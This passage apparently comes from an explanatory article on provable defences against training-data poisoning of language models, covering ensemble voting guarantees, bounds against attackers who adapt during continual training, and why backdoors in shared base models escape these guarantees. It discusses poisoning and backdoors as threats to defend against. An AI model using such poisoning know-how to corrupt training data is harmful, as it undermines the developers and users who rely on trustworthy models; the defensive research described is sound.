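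Longer text is harder to protect, because changing one token changes the input for all later ones. Ghitu and Wicker also trained ensembles of 20 models on preference data. With ordinary voting, they could guarantee that a single poisoned example would not change about the first six tokens of an answer, on average. A better voting rule raised this to about eight. Against nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered about one token at most. Ruling out one specified harmful answer is easier than ruling out every change, and this guarantee extended to 20 tokens or more against one poisoned example.

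### Attackers who adapt during training

Voting assumes a fixed dataset, but some models learn continuously from user feedback, and an attacker can watch the model and adjust the poison. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derived bounds for this case. Let θ be the current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next update, z the attacker's data point and ℓ(θ) the damage. For any function λ, the long-run average damage is at most the largest possible value of

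E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ),

over all θ and all z that the attacker may submit. The bound holds because the rises and falls of λ cancel out over a long run, leaving only the average of ℓ.

Suppose a model estimates a mean with the update θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz. Clean points average 0. An attacker supplies a share ε of the points and wants θ to be as high as possible, so ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, all the terms in θ cancel and the expression becomes εz. If the attacker supplies 5% of the points and none may exceed 10, the average estimate can't exceed 0.5, however the attacker adapts. An attacker who always submits 10 reaches this limit, so the bound can't be improved.

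Bose and colleagues calculated such bounds for means and linear classifiers, and used them to choose training settings that limit the damage. They also applied the bounds to a simple reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed BERT embeddings. They left deep learning, where the embeddings change during training, to future work.

### The distance to full language models

Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees cover only the data used after pretraining. All the voting models start from the same base model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once. Ghitu and Wicker also leave backdoors with triggers as an open problem.

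A developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models, all in agreement, for their vote to guarantee a result against 250 poisoned pretraining documents. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among them would give each model about 12 billion, the amount Souly and colleagues used for a model with 600 million parameters.
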